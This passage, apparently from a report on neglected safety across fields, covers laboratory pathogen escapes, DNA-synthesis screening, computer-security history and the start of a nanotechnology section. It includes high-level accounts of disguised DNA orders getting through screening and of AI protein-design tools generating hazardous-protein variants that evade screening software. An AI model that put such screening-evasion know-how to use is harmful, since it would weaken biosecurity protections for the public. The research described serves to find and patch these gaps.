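Two years earlier, in May 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus had appeared in north-east China and soon spread around the world. Human H1N1 had been extinct since 1957. Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass from person to person, yet its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*. Somebody must have kept the virus in storage for most of the time between. It mainly affected people under about 20, who had no immunity to it.

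How it got out is less clear. A laboratory worker may have caught it, or it may have escaped from a trial of a vaccine containing live, weakened virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait that scientists give to viruses for such vaccines. No government has accepted responsibility, and estimates of the death toll vary widely.

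In April 1976, the year before the H1N1 pandemic of 1977, a World Health Organization meeting urged "extreme caution" in developing live vaccines from another H1N1 strain, after reports that several investigators planned to do so. If a vaccine trial caused the pandemic, its organisers took a risk that specialists had just described, but the warning matters much less if a laboratory worker caught the virus by accident. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2005) describes the warning, and adds that in 2005 laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2, another extinct influenza virus, by mistake in routine test kits.

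The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved, so it can't count as evidence for or against neglect.

### The American lapses of 2014

The United States greatly expanded its research on dangerous pathogens after letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the autumn of 2001, killing five of them. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence institute, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The government tightened its checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens, but it also paid for many more laboratories. By 2008 the country had 1,362 laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Research meant to improve security therefore created more opportunities for accidents and for insiders to steal pathogens.

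In June 2014, staff at a bioterrorism laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent anthrax to colleagues in less secure laboratories, wrongly believing they had killed it. Dozens of employees were at risk, though none fell ill. The CDC's inquiry found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for the work and had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked. A CDC laboratory had sent out live anthrax by a similar mistake in 2006.

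Another CDC laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild poultry virus with H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The laboratory sent the mixture to an agriculture department laboratory, which reported the problem in May 2014 after its chickens unexpectedly died. The CDC's leaders did not hear about the contamination for more than six weeks.

Then, on 1 July, workers found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington. International agreement allows only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to keep the virus. Tests showed that the virus in at least two of the vials was still alive.

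The CDC temporarily stopped shipments from its high-containment laboratories and created a senior post for laboratory safety. The White House asked federal laboratories to check what was in their freezers. These measures came too late to stop a longer series of mistakes at an army laboratory in Utah. In 2015 the Defense Department found that the laboratory had been shipping live anthrax that was supposed to be dead for about a decade, and that the shipments had reached nearly 200 laboratories.

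The 2014 accidents also revived an argument about gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In early 2012, after two teams had made H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause that lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Unlike the Asilomar pause, this one came after the riskiest experiments. The government stopped funding some of this research in October 2014 and resumed funding it in 2017 with extra reviews.

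Supporters think such work helps people recognise dangerous strains and prepare for them. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?*, argued that the promised benefits had not yet appeared, while the risks were significant. A federal policy of July 2026 bans government funding for the most dangerous experiments and requires institutions to check all their life-science projects for such experiments, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

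### How often pathogens escape

In 2024, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues published the fullest recent count of laboratory incidents, using reports from around the world between 2000 and 2021. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* gives their total as 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens, and links 69% of the incidents to workers' procedural errors. About half of the infections were with a common type of *Salmonella* that is a nuisance in teaching laboratories but not a global threat. The count also includes SARS, which escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In Beijing it spread outside the laboratory and killed the mother of an infected researcher.

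A total of 309 infections over 22 years is about 14 a year worldwide, which seems too low. Canada requires laboratories to report infections, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections, or about 1.5 a year. Canada therefore has about a tenth of the worldwide figure with half of one per cent of the world's people. It has more laboratories per person than most countries, but probably not twenty times as many. It is more likely that most infections elsewhere are never published.

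The CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010 under US rules that cover only a list of especially dangerous pathogens. Eleven of the reports involved infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. With about 10,600 approved workers, that is roughly 1.5 reported infections a year for every 10,000 workers. The rate for other pathogens could be much higher or lower.

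Nobody can calculate the true rate of laboratory infections, because nobody knows how many occur or how much work is done with pathogens. A private American laboratory that works with a pathogen outside the official list may have no duty to report an infection, and many countries have no such duty at all. A technician with an upset stomach may never learn whether she caught the infection at work, and if she does know, she may fear losing her job if she reports it. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that lists of incidents rely heavily on self-reporting. Nobody knows exactly how many level-3 laboratories exist, though there are probably several thousand. A country that starts to require reports will also look more dangerous than one that doesn't, because more of its infections will be recorded.

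This uncertainty matters because small risks add up across laboratories. If each of the 1,362 American laboratories had one escape every 1,000 years, the country would have more than one a year. If each had one every 100,000 years, the country would have one about every 73 years. Laboratory managers would find it almost impossible to tell from their own experience which rate was right.

### Money for biosafety research

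Containing pathogens is expensive. A new federal laboratory for animal diseases in Kansas cost about $1.25 billion, much of it to keep pathogens inside. Research on which precautions work is a separate expense, and no government appears to publish a total for it.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main American funder of infectious disease research, spends more than $6 billion a year, though much of that goes to subjects such as allergies that need no high containment. The closest figure for comparison is the $5 million a year that a House bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would authorise for DNA-order screening standards. That is less than 0.1% of the institute's budget, but the money is only proposed, and screening is a security measure. The share spent on safety cannot be calculated from these figures.

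The lack of a figure suggests that few officials treat biosafety research as a field with its own needs. If procedural errors cause most known incidents, a laboratory director would want to know whether better training, simpler equipment or shorter shifts would prevent more of them. Experiments to find out would cost far less than a billion-dollar building. This looks like neglect, although the evidence is only indirect.

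### What DNA companies check

In 2002 scientists in New York State showed that they could make infectious poliovirus without a sample of the virus, using short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. Companies make such DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as text. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that some firms began checking orders for dangerous sequences soon after the 2001 anthrax letters. The American government did not issue even voluntary guidance until 2010.

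A company that screens properly checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the company investigates who the customer is, where they work and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to make it. The company may also report the order to the authorities.

The early screening system had obvious gaps. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper screening system without human review, but withdrew it after critics called it less effective than what many firms already did. That November five companies, including both manufacturers, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree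 to a common screening protocol.

The protocol binds only companies that choose to join. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a rival that skips it may win the sale. Most of the harm from a misused order would also fall on people other than the buyer and seller. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that 20% of orders still go unscreened.

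Tests suggest that screening often fails even where companies do it. In work reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. In the companies' defence, the pieces were harmless on their own and the buyer was a real research organisation. A criminal without such an affiliation might have had more trouble, but the test gives no reason to rely on screening software alone.

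AI has created another weakness in screening. Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI tools can design proteins that may do the same thing with a different sequence. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested this on computers in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands got past the software. They did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The researchers found the problem before anyone was known to have exploited it, and they developed a patch with the software's makers before publishing. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the improved software still missed a small fraction.

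### American rules from 2024 to 2026

A federal advisory board recommended in December 2006 that the government set mandatory screening standards and tie research funding to the use of companies that met them. Eighteen years later, the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) adopted the second recommendation. The framework applied only to buyers with federal research money. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that these buyers make up roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA.

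The framework rested on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In May Trump signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the order also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding. Officials missed the 90-day deadline by 15 months. While companies waited, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

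The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the changes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, will do most of the checking.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
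|---|---|---|
| Buyers it binds | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| Shortest order that suppliers must screen | 200 nucleotides at first, with 50 planned from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who checks the suppliers | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST |
| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Rules for their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that approved software has not authorised |

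A buyer who breaks the new rules can lose federal funding and become ineligible for it for up to five years. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, NIST's part depends on future funding, and a later president can change it. The policy also leaves out buyers without federal money, even though Trump's order had aimed to include them. Two bills in Congress would cover the whole market. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the European Union is considering a similar law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. They support compulsory screening but warn that badly designed rules could favour large companies, which can more easily afford the paperwork.

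An epidemic could do so much harm that even a small risk of one would justify screening DNA orders. The yearly risk looks small because there is no known case of an attacker using ordered DNA to make a pathogen, buying DNA is only the first step in a difficult process, and there are other ways to get hold of a pathogen. The industry already knows how to screen orders and wants the government to require it.

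### The four questions

Governments spent generously on containment but apparently very little on research into preventing mistakes. DNA companies themselves paid most of the cost of screening.

Nobody outside the Soviet military could stop unsafe work at Compound 19. American laboratories had detailed rules, but no single agency was responsible for all the high-containment ones. The CDC helped enforce the rules on dangerous pathogens while running some of the laboratories itself. The DNA companies' consortium has no power over firms that don't join.

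DNA companies began taking precautions before any known attack with their products and years before the government gave them guidance. The CDC and the army corrected their handling of anthrax only after the same kind of mistake had happened repeatedly.

Screening has probably made misuse harder, but nobody can measure by how much. The Sverdlovsk accident killed people, but no one is known to have died from the American accidents of 2014 and 2015. The clearest neglect was the Soviet military's decision not to inform doctors, followed by the CDC's failure to prevent a repeat of its 2006 mistake. In DNA synthesis, the government was slower than the leading companies to take security seriously.

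## Software and the internet

Software companies mostly waited until their products had been misused before addressing security, whereas companies that make DNA to order began checking their customers before any misuse was known. By 1974 specialists had explained to the American military why its computers were insecure and what more secure ones would cost, but commercial software makers did little about the problem for almost thirty years.

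### What specialists knew by 1974

Early computers ran one job at a time, usually in a locked room. In the 1960s engineers developed time-sharing, which lets many people use the same machine at once from separate terminals. This made computers much cheaper to use, but it also meant that a clerk with no security clearance might use the same machine that stored secret war plans.

In 1967 the Pentagon's research agency formed a task force on computer security under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. In the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), Ware's group concluded that existing technology could protect secrets if cleared users worked at guarded terminals on protected lines, but not if the same system also served uncleared users over ordinary lines. The group wanted designers to build security into future computers from the start, and thought industry should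 see its report. But the Pentagon classified the report as confidential, although everything in it could be found in a good technical library. Rand reissued it for the public in 1979.

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the report of an air force panel, found that designers had built operating systems, the programs that control a computer and keep its users apart, to cope with accidents. The designers had dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for their commercial customers. Friendly experts known as tiger teams had tried to break into such systems, and every attempt that the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel added that a tiger team's failure to break in would not show that a system was secure.

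The panel estimated what it would cost to improve a system and what an attacker would then have to spend to break in:

| Approach | Cost to the owner | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | Nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | At least $100,000 |
| Redesign the whole system | $10 million | Attack blocked |

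The last row was only a forecast, but the second was based partly on experience. After a break-in, the manufacturer and a user of one large system spent 10 to 15 person-years making and testing more than 250 changes. A second team then broke in with less than a week's work.

The air force was already paying for the lack of security. It bought separate computers for secret work, ran some of that work at night, and cleared people who would not otherwise have needed clearance. The panel estimated that this cost about $100 million a year. The research programme it proposed would have cost roughly $30 million over six years, including about $8 million for a secure prototype.

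Multics, a time-sharing system that Honeywell sold, was harder to attack than most systems because its designers had made security a main goal from the beginning. When the air force proposed improving its security further, Honeywell at first declined, saying it was secure enough. Two air force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show that it wasn't. They needed at most 257 hours of work, about six weeks for one person, and $1,560 of computer time to find and exploit the flaws they reported in 1974. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their report and looks back on it.

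They also planted a trap door, a hidden way around the controls, in the copy of Multics that developers used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They made it harmless, though changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell unknowingly delivered it to the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted that it existed, but nobody found it until about a year later.

In August 1976, despite a specific warning about computer security, the air force ordered an end to all its work on the problem. That included a project to fix it by rebuilding Multics around a small core that engineers could check completely. Karger and Schell maintain that the work was going well, cost little by military standards and had support from users in the army, navy and air force. Schell had managed the research, so he is not a neutral witness. The air force could also argue that separate machines kept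 its secrets safe and that nobody had yet caught an enemy planting a trap door. But those machines and the other precautions cost about three times as much each year as the whole six-year research programme would have cost, so the air force could have afforded to continue it.

### What the internet's designers put first

The Pentagon's research agency was also paying for the internet, which linked its existing networks of computers. David Clark of MIT, one of the chief designers, later explained their priorities. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, lists seven goals in order of importance:

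1. Communication must continue when networks or connecting machines fail.
2. The internet must support several types of service.
3. It must work with many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations must be able to manage their own parts.
5. It must be cost-effective.
6. Connecting a computer must take little effort.
7. Managers must be able to account for the resources people use.

Security is missing from the list of goals. The first goal sounds related, but Clark points out in a 2013 commentary that his original text did not even hint that an attacker might cause the failures. He found it "somewhat odd" that the word "security" had not come up. In about 2008, he drew up a list of goals for a future internet and put security first.

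Vint Cerf, another of the internet's designers, has said that he worked on a secure version with the National Security Agency in the 1970s, but could not share the encryption with the universities building the public network because it was secret.

The early choices are hard to call neglect. The network linked a small number of research institutions whose users mostly trusted one another, and strict controls would have made it harder to connect new machines. A more secure network might have lost out to one that was easier to connect to. The designers are more open to criticism for keeping the same priorities while the network grew.

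On 2 November 1988, a few months after Clark's paper appeared, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it made so many copies that it overwhelmed the machines. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, or about a tenth of the 60,000 that the GAO counted on the internet. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but the GAO warned that a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

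One way the worm got into computers was through a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, such as a name, and an attacker sends something longer. If the program does not check the length, the extra text overwrites neighbouring memory and can make the computer run the attacker's instructions. Multics had largely avoided this fault. Karger and Schell explain that its designers wrote it mostly in PL/I, a programming language that normally cuts off text that is too long. The machines that Morris attacked ran software written in C, which leaves the check to the programmer.

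Nobody had the authority to make every site fix its machines. The internet consisted of more than 500 networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. GAO told Congress in *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) that the lack of a central point for security was among the weaknesses that had helped the worm spread. The Pentagon's research agency set up an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks of the worm's release, but the centre could only warn and advise.

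### Why insecure software sold

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that insecurity, which engineers had usually treated as a technical problem, was at least as much a problem of incentives.

His argument starts with the value of an early lead. People want the operating system that runs the most programs, and programmers write for the system with the most users. Switching later is expensive, so the company that gets ahead may keep most of the market for years. A company therefore has good reason to release its product early and fix it later. It also has to attract outside programmers, who dislike strict security controls because they make programming harder.

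Suppose two companies each have a 50% chance of winning a market worth $1 billion in profit. A security review would cost one of them $5 million and delay its product, cutting its chance of winning to 40%. On average, the review would save its customers $300 million and the company $20 million. The company would lose $105 million by doing the review and save only $20 million, so it skips the review. But $100 million of that loss is profit that would go to its rival, so for the two companies and the customers combined, the review would cost $5 million and save $320 million.

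Customers usually cannot recognise a secure product, so they have little reason to pay more for one. Economists call this a lemons market, after the American slang for a bad used car. If buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay extra for a good one, and honest sellers leave the market. Ross Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, applies this to phone apps and antivirus programs, whose makers may do better to buy advertising than to hire security engineers. He adds that even large banks lack the experts to assess the products they buy.

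The people who could prevent a loss often do not bear it. In his 2001 paper, Anderson used cash machines as an example. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to show that the customer was wrong, while British customers had to show that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud, even though they spent more on security than American banks did.

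Attackers also have a numerical advantage, as an example adapted from Anderson shows. Suppose a program has a million flaws, and testers find each one on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find and fix about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. This is why 250 repairs improved the security of the system that the air force panel described so little. Defenders do much better if they can remove a whole type of flaw at once.

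Anderson's account explains the software of the 1990s well. It also allows for security to improve later, because a company that has already won its market has less to lose from delay.

### Microsoft changes course

By 2001 Microsoft had won the market for personal computer operating systems, and its customers were angry. In July a worm called Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Another, Nimda, followed in September. The worms exposed security problems to buyers who could not judge security in advance. Gartner, a technology advisory firm, then told businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to the server.

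On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent an email to all employees. When they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security." The next month Microsoft stopped developing new features for Windows. About 8,500 people took security training and then searched the existing code for flaws. Managers had planned for a month, but the work took roughly two and cost an estimated $100 million, about 0.35% of the company's revenue for the year.

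A single search would not have stopped programmers from adding new flaws. Microsoft therefore turned the work into a routine, the Security Development Lifecycle, which it made compulsory for most of its important products in 2004. Steve Lipner, who led this effort, had been a member of the air force panel in 1972. The routine went roughly as follows:

1. Engineers take security training every year.
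2. At the start of a project, the central security team assigns an adviser, and the project team decides which kinds of flaw would be serious enough to stop a release.
3. Designers draw a diagram of how data moves through the product. At each point where it comes from somebody they do not trust, they ask what an attacker could do. They also switch off features that most people do not need.
4. Programmers avoid a list of dangerous functions and run tools that search their code for common mistakes.
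5. Testers bombard the program with malformed input to see whether it fails, and the team reviews old code again.
6. Before release, the central security team carries out a final review. It can send the product back.
7. After release, a response team handles reports of new flaws, and engineers look for the error in the process that let each one through.

The last two steps matter most here. The sixth gave security staff some power over a release date. Their counterparts at Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory, never had such power over a weapon. The seventh made each failure useful for preventing others.

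Microsoft's own figures show a large improvement:

| Older product | Newer product | What Microsoft counted | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Serious security bulletins in the first year | 62 | 24 |
| Windows XP | Windows Vista | Vulnerabilities disclosed in the first year | 119 | 66 |
| SQL Server 2000 | SQL Server 2005 | Vulnerabilities disclosed in the first three years | 34 | 3 |

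These counts have several weaknesses. Microsoft chose the comparisons, and one bulletin may cover several flaws. The number of known flaws also depends on how hard outsiders look, and they may have looked less hard at Vista because far fewer people bought it than XP. The first search also missed a serious flaw that the Blaster worm used to spread in August 2003. That flaw was present in Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows released after the search.

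There is some outside evidence, however. Late in 2012 the antivirus company Kaspersky reported that no Microsoft product was among the ten most common sources of vulnerabilities on its customers' computers. Kaspersky gave much of the credit to automatic updates, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better programming.

The improvement did not last everywhere. In 2023 hackers linked to China stole email from senior American officials, using a stolen key to forge the digital passes that Microsoft's cloud service accepted. A federal review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had not yet built a system to replace them automatically. The board called the company's security culture inadequate. In May 2024 chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to put security ahead of other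 priorities, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier.

Microsoft is a counterexample to the claim that companies will not take security seriously, but it is weak evidence that markets alone are enough. It acted after years of damage to its customers, and once it was rich enough to afford the delay.

### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL, a free collection of code that encrypts traffic between computers, had no pressure from shareholders or rivals, but it was very short of money. By 2014, most of the world's web servers relied on software that used it. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote that it received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also earned money from consulting, but only one person worked on the code full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

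On 7 April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that a volunteer had added by mistake just over two years before. OpenSSL let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. If an attacker sent one letter but stated a length of 64,000, the server returned the letter and nearly 64,000 characters of whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and the server's secret keys. The internet research firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million secure websites were vulnerable.

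The programmer had left out a length check, and the colleague who reviewed his work had missed the omission. More staff would have made the mistake more likely to be caught, though not certain. The companies that used OpenSSL had paid almost nothing towards its maintenance. Each could reasonably think that its contribution would mainly benefit others, including its competitors.

Within three weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, about a dozen large technology companies had each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years to a Linux Foundation fund. The pledges came to more than $1.2 million a year for OpenSSL and other neglected projects. Part of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit. Each contribution was tiny for a company of that size, which makes the companies' earlier failure to fund this work look worse. They could easily have found out how few people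 maintained OpenSSL, though they had no specific warning of Heartbleed.

The fund reached only some of the projects that needed it. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigating why logins took half a second too long found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used file-compression tool. Its overworked volunteer maintainer had accepted help from a stranger, who spent about two years gaining his trust.

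### Therac-25 and the Space Shuttle

Software can also kill people when nobody attacks it. The Therac-25, made by the government-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated cancer with radiation. It could fire a weak beam of electrons directly at the patient, or a much stronger one at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. If the strong beam fired with the target out of place, the patient received a massive overdose. Earlier models had separate electrical or mechanical devices to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 the company relied mainly on software, some of it reused from the older machines.

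In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that one programmer had written the software over several years, with little documentation. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, with no apparent justification.

Six overdoses occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. After the second, the company blamed a faulty switch, changed it, and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, corrected a typing mistake within a few seconds, before the machine had finished setting itself up, and the machine fired the strong beam without the target. The company's engineers told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks later it happened again there, and the hospital's physicist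 worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. The company's first remedy was to tell hospitals to remove a key from the keyboard.

*Assurance and Sustainability* reports that three patients died and three more were injured. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault, but there it only blew a fuse, because a separate device blocked the beam. The manufacturer neglected safety by removing a working protection and then ignoring repeated warnings.

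The software that flew the Space Shuttle was at the other extreme. *They Write the Right Stuff*, Charles Fishman's 1996 article in *Fast Company*, described the team that wrote it. About 260 people in Houston maintained a program of 420,000 lines for $35 million a year, or roughly $83 a line. The last three versions had one known error each, and the last 11 had 17 in total. Fishman wrote that a commercial program of similar complexity would have had about 5,000.

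Before anyone changed the program, the team and NASA agreed on exactly what the new code should do. A change that affected 1.5% of the program needed 2,500 pages of specifications. One group wrote the code and another, with its own managers, tried to find mistakes in it. The team recorded every error and changed whatever part of its process had let the error through.

Few companies could work this way. NASA was a single expert customer, the computers never changed without warning, and a failure would have killed the crew in public view. A company that spent $83 a line each year on a word processor would soon lose its customers. The Shuttle software shows that programmers can write very reliable code when somebody will pay for it, but not that all software should be written this way.

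NASA launched *Challenger* with seals that its project manager knew were a risk. In 2003 it lost *Columbia*, and another seven people, after a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing. Managers had seen foam come off on earlier flights and had come to accept it. NASA had the same incentive to avoid these accidents as to avoid a software failure, so incentives alone cannot explain why it was so much more careful about software.

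Hospital equipment still gets less attention than its safety record deserves. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein. On two pumps with the same model name, a nurse has to press different keys to raise the dose. Ross Anderson reports estimates that pumps kill as many people as cars do, including tens of thousands a year in the United States. These estimates are hard to verify because the patients are already ill and hospitals often do not notice that a pump caused the death. He also says that American regulators budget about half a day of engineering time for a paper review of each device. By comparison, he and his colleagues had two weeks of one person's time to assess a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

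### Safer languages and a voluntary pledge

Memory-safety flaws, such as buffer overflows, remained the largest group of serious vulnerabilities in many products long after the Morris worm. In 2019 they made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google then began writing more of its new code in languages that prevent such mistakes, chiefly Rust. The share fell to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025.

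The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not fall only because other problems had grown. These are Google's figures about its own product, but they are still impressive because the company did not have to rewrite its old code. Most memory-safety flaws are in new or recently changed code, and engineers gradually find and remove the ones in older code. The 1972 panel was right that patching individual flaws would not make a system secure, but it was too pessimistic about how much engineers could improve a system without starting again.

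Multics had shown the advantage of a safer language about half a century earlier. C was faster and needed less memory, which mattered a lot on the small computers of the 1970s. These advantages mattered much less by the 1990s, but by then companies had built most of their systems on C.

The American government tried to persuade software companies to improve their security. In May 2024 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that 68 of them had signed a "Secure by Design" pledge to work towards seven goals within a year, such as removing default passwords and making whole types of flaw less common. By early 2025 more than 250 had signed. Companies faced no penalty for missing the goals and reported on their own progress. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led the work, left CISA in April 2025, and the agency lost about a third of its staff that year. In June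 President Trump cancelled a plan from the last days of the previous administration for the government to check its software suppliers' claims about how securely they worked.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will require makers of most products with digital parts to design them securely and fix flaws for years after sale. Its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether the law works.

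### What a security budget shows

Companies also spend money to protect the software they buy. IANS, a research firm, interviewed 500 American security executives for its 2026 survey. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 55% of them had flat or shrinking budgets and that the median budget did not grow. Among companies backed by venture capital, 71% increased their budgets, compared with 52% of companies listed on a stock exchange. IANS concluded that budget growth depended most on ownership and financial performance, neither of which measures the danger a company faces.

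The 2025 edition of the survey put security at 10.9% of spending on information technology, down from 11.9% the year before. The average security budget still grew by 4%, so the smaller share does not necessarily mean declining effort. A company whose security budget grew by 4% would show the same fall in share if its total technology spending had risen by about 14%, perhaps because it was buying AI systems.

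These budgets also belong to the buyers of software, who spend part of the money coping with flaws that the sellers left in, just as the air force once paid for extra computers because it could not trust the ones it had. A large security budget can therefore be a sign that sellers neglected security. If they made safer products, buyers could spend less and be more secure.

Managers have another reason to watch such surveys. According to *Secure Systems Development*, courts judge professional negligence by what competent people in the same field normally do, which encourages companies to follow one another. After a breach, a security manager who spent the usual share is easier to defend than one who spent less, whatever the actual risk. If most companies spend too little, this keeps their spending too low. They can't find the right amount from a survey because, as in the Gordon-Loeb model,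 it depends on the possible loss and on what the next dollar would prevent.

### The four questions

Often, a small amount of money would have made the greatest difference. OpenSSL needed money for a few more salaries, and Microsoft's development halt in 2002 cost a fraction of 1% of its revenue. The Shuttle's software was expensive only relative to its size.

Security staff had little authority in most of the industry until Microsoft gave its central team a role in approving releases. Even at Microsoft, later managers kept an old cryptographic key in use to keep a service reliable. Nobody had authority over the internet as a whole. The companies that depended on OpenSSL had the means to maintain it, but no single company was responsible for doing so.

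Security research began very early, but companies were very slow to apply it. The designers of the first internet protocols had a reasonable excuse for neglecting security. The companies that connected millions of customers to the internet in the late 1990s did not, because they had seen the Morris worm and the main technical lessons had been in print for more than twenty years.

Results improved wherever organisations removed whole types of flaw or gave somebody the job of finding them. How much harm the long delay did is harder to say. In 2002 Karger and Schell thought it unthinkable that another thirty years could pass without either horrific computer disasters or effective security in ordinary products. Twenty-four years later, neither has fully come about. Cheap, insecure software has brought enormous benefits, and most of its victims have lost money rather than their lives. Software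 makers clearly neglected security in the 1990s, because they left out cheap precautions against attacks they had already seen. That does not mean the world would have been better off if they had waited until their products were as reliable as the Space Shuttle's software.

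## Nanotechnology

The American government has reported since 2005 how much of its nanotechnology research money goes to safety, whereas software companies have never had to publish how much they spend on making their products secure. Outsiders can therefore track the share of nanotechnology research money spent on safety over about twenty years, and see how much it depends on what officials count as safety research.

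Nanotechnology means making and using materials with features between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Familiar substances can behave differently at this scale. Gold, for example, is normally inert but speeds up chemical reactions when its particles are this small. By 2006 companies were selling sunscreens, stain-resistant clothes and food supplements that they said used nanotechnology.

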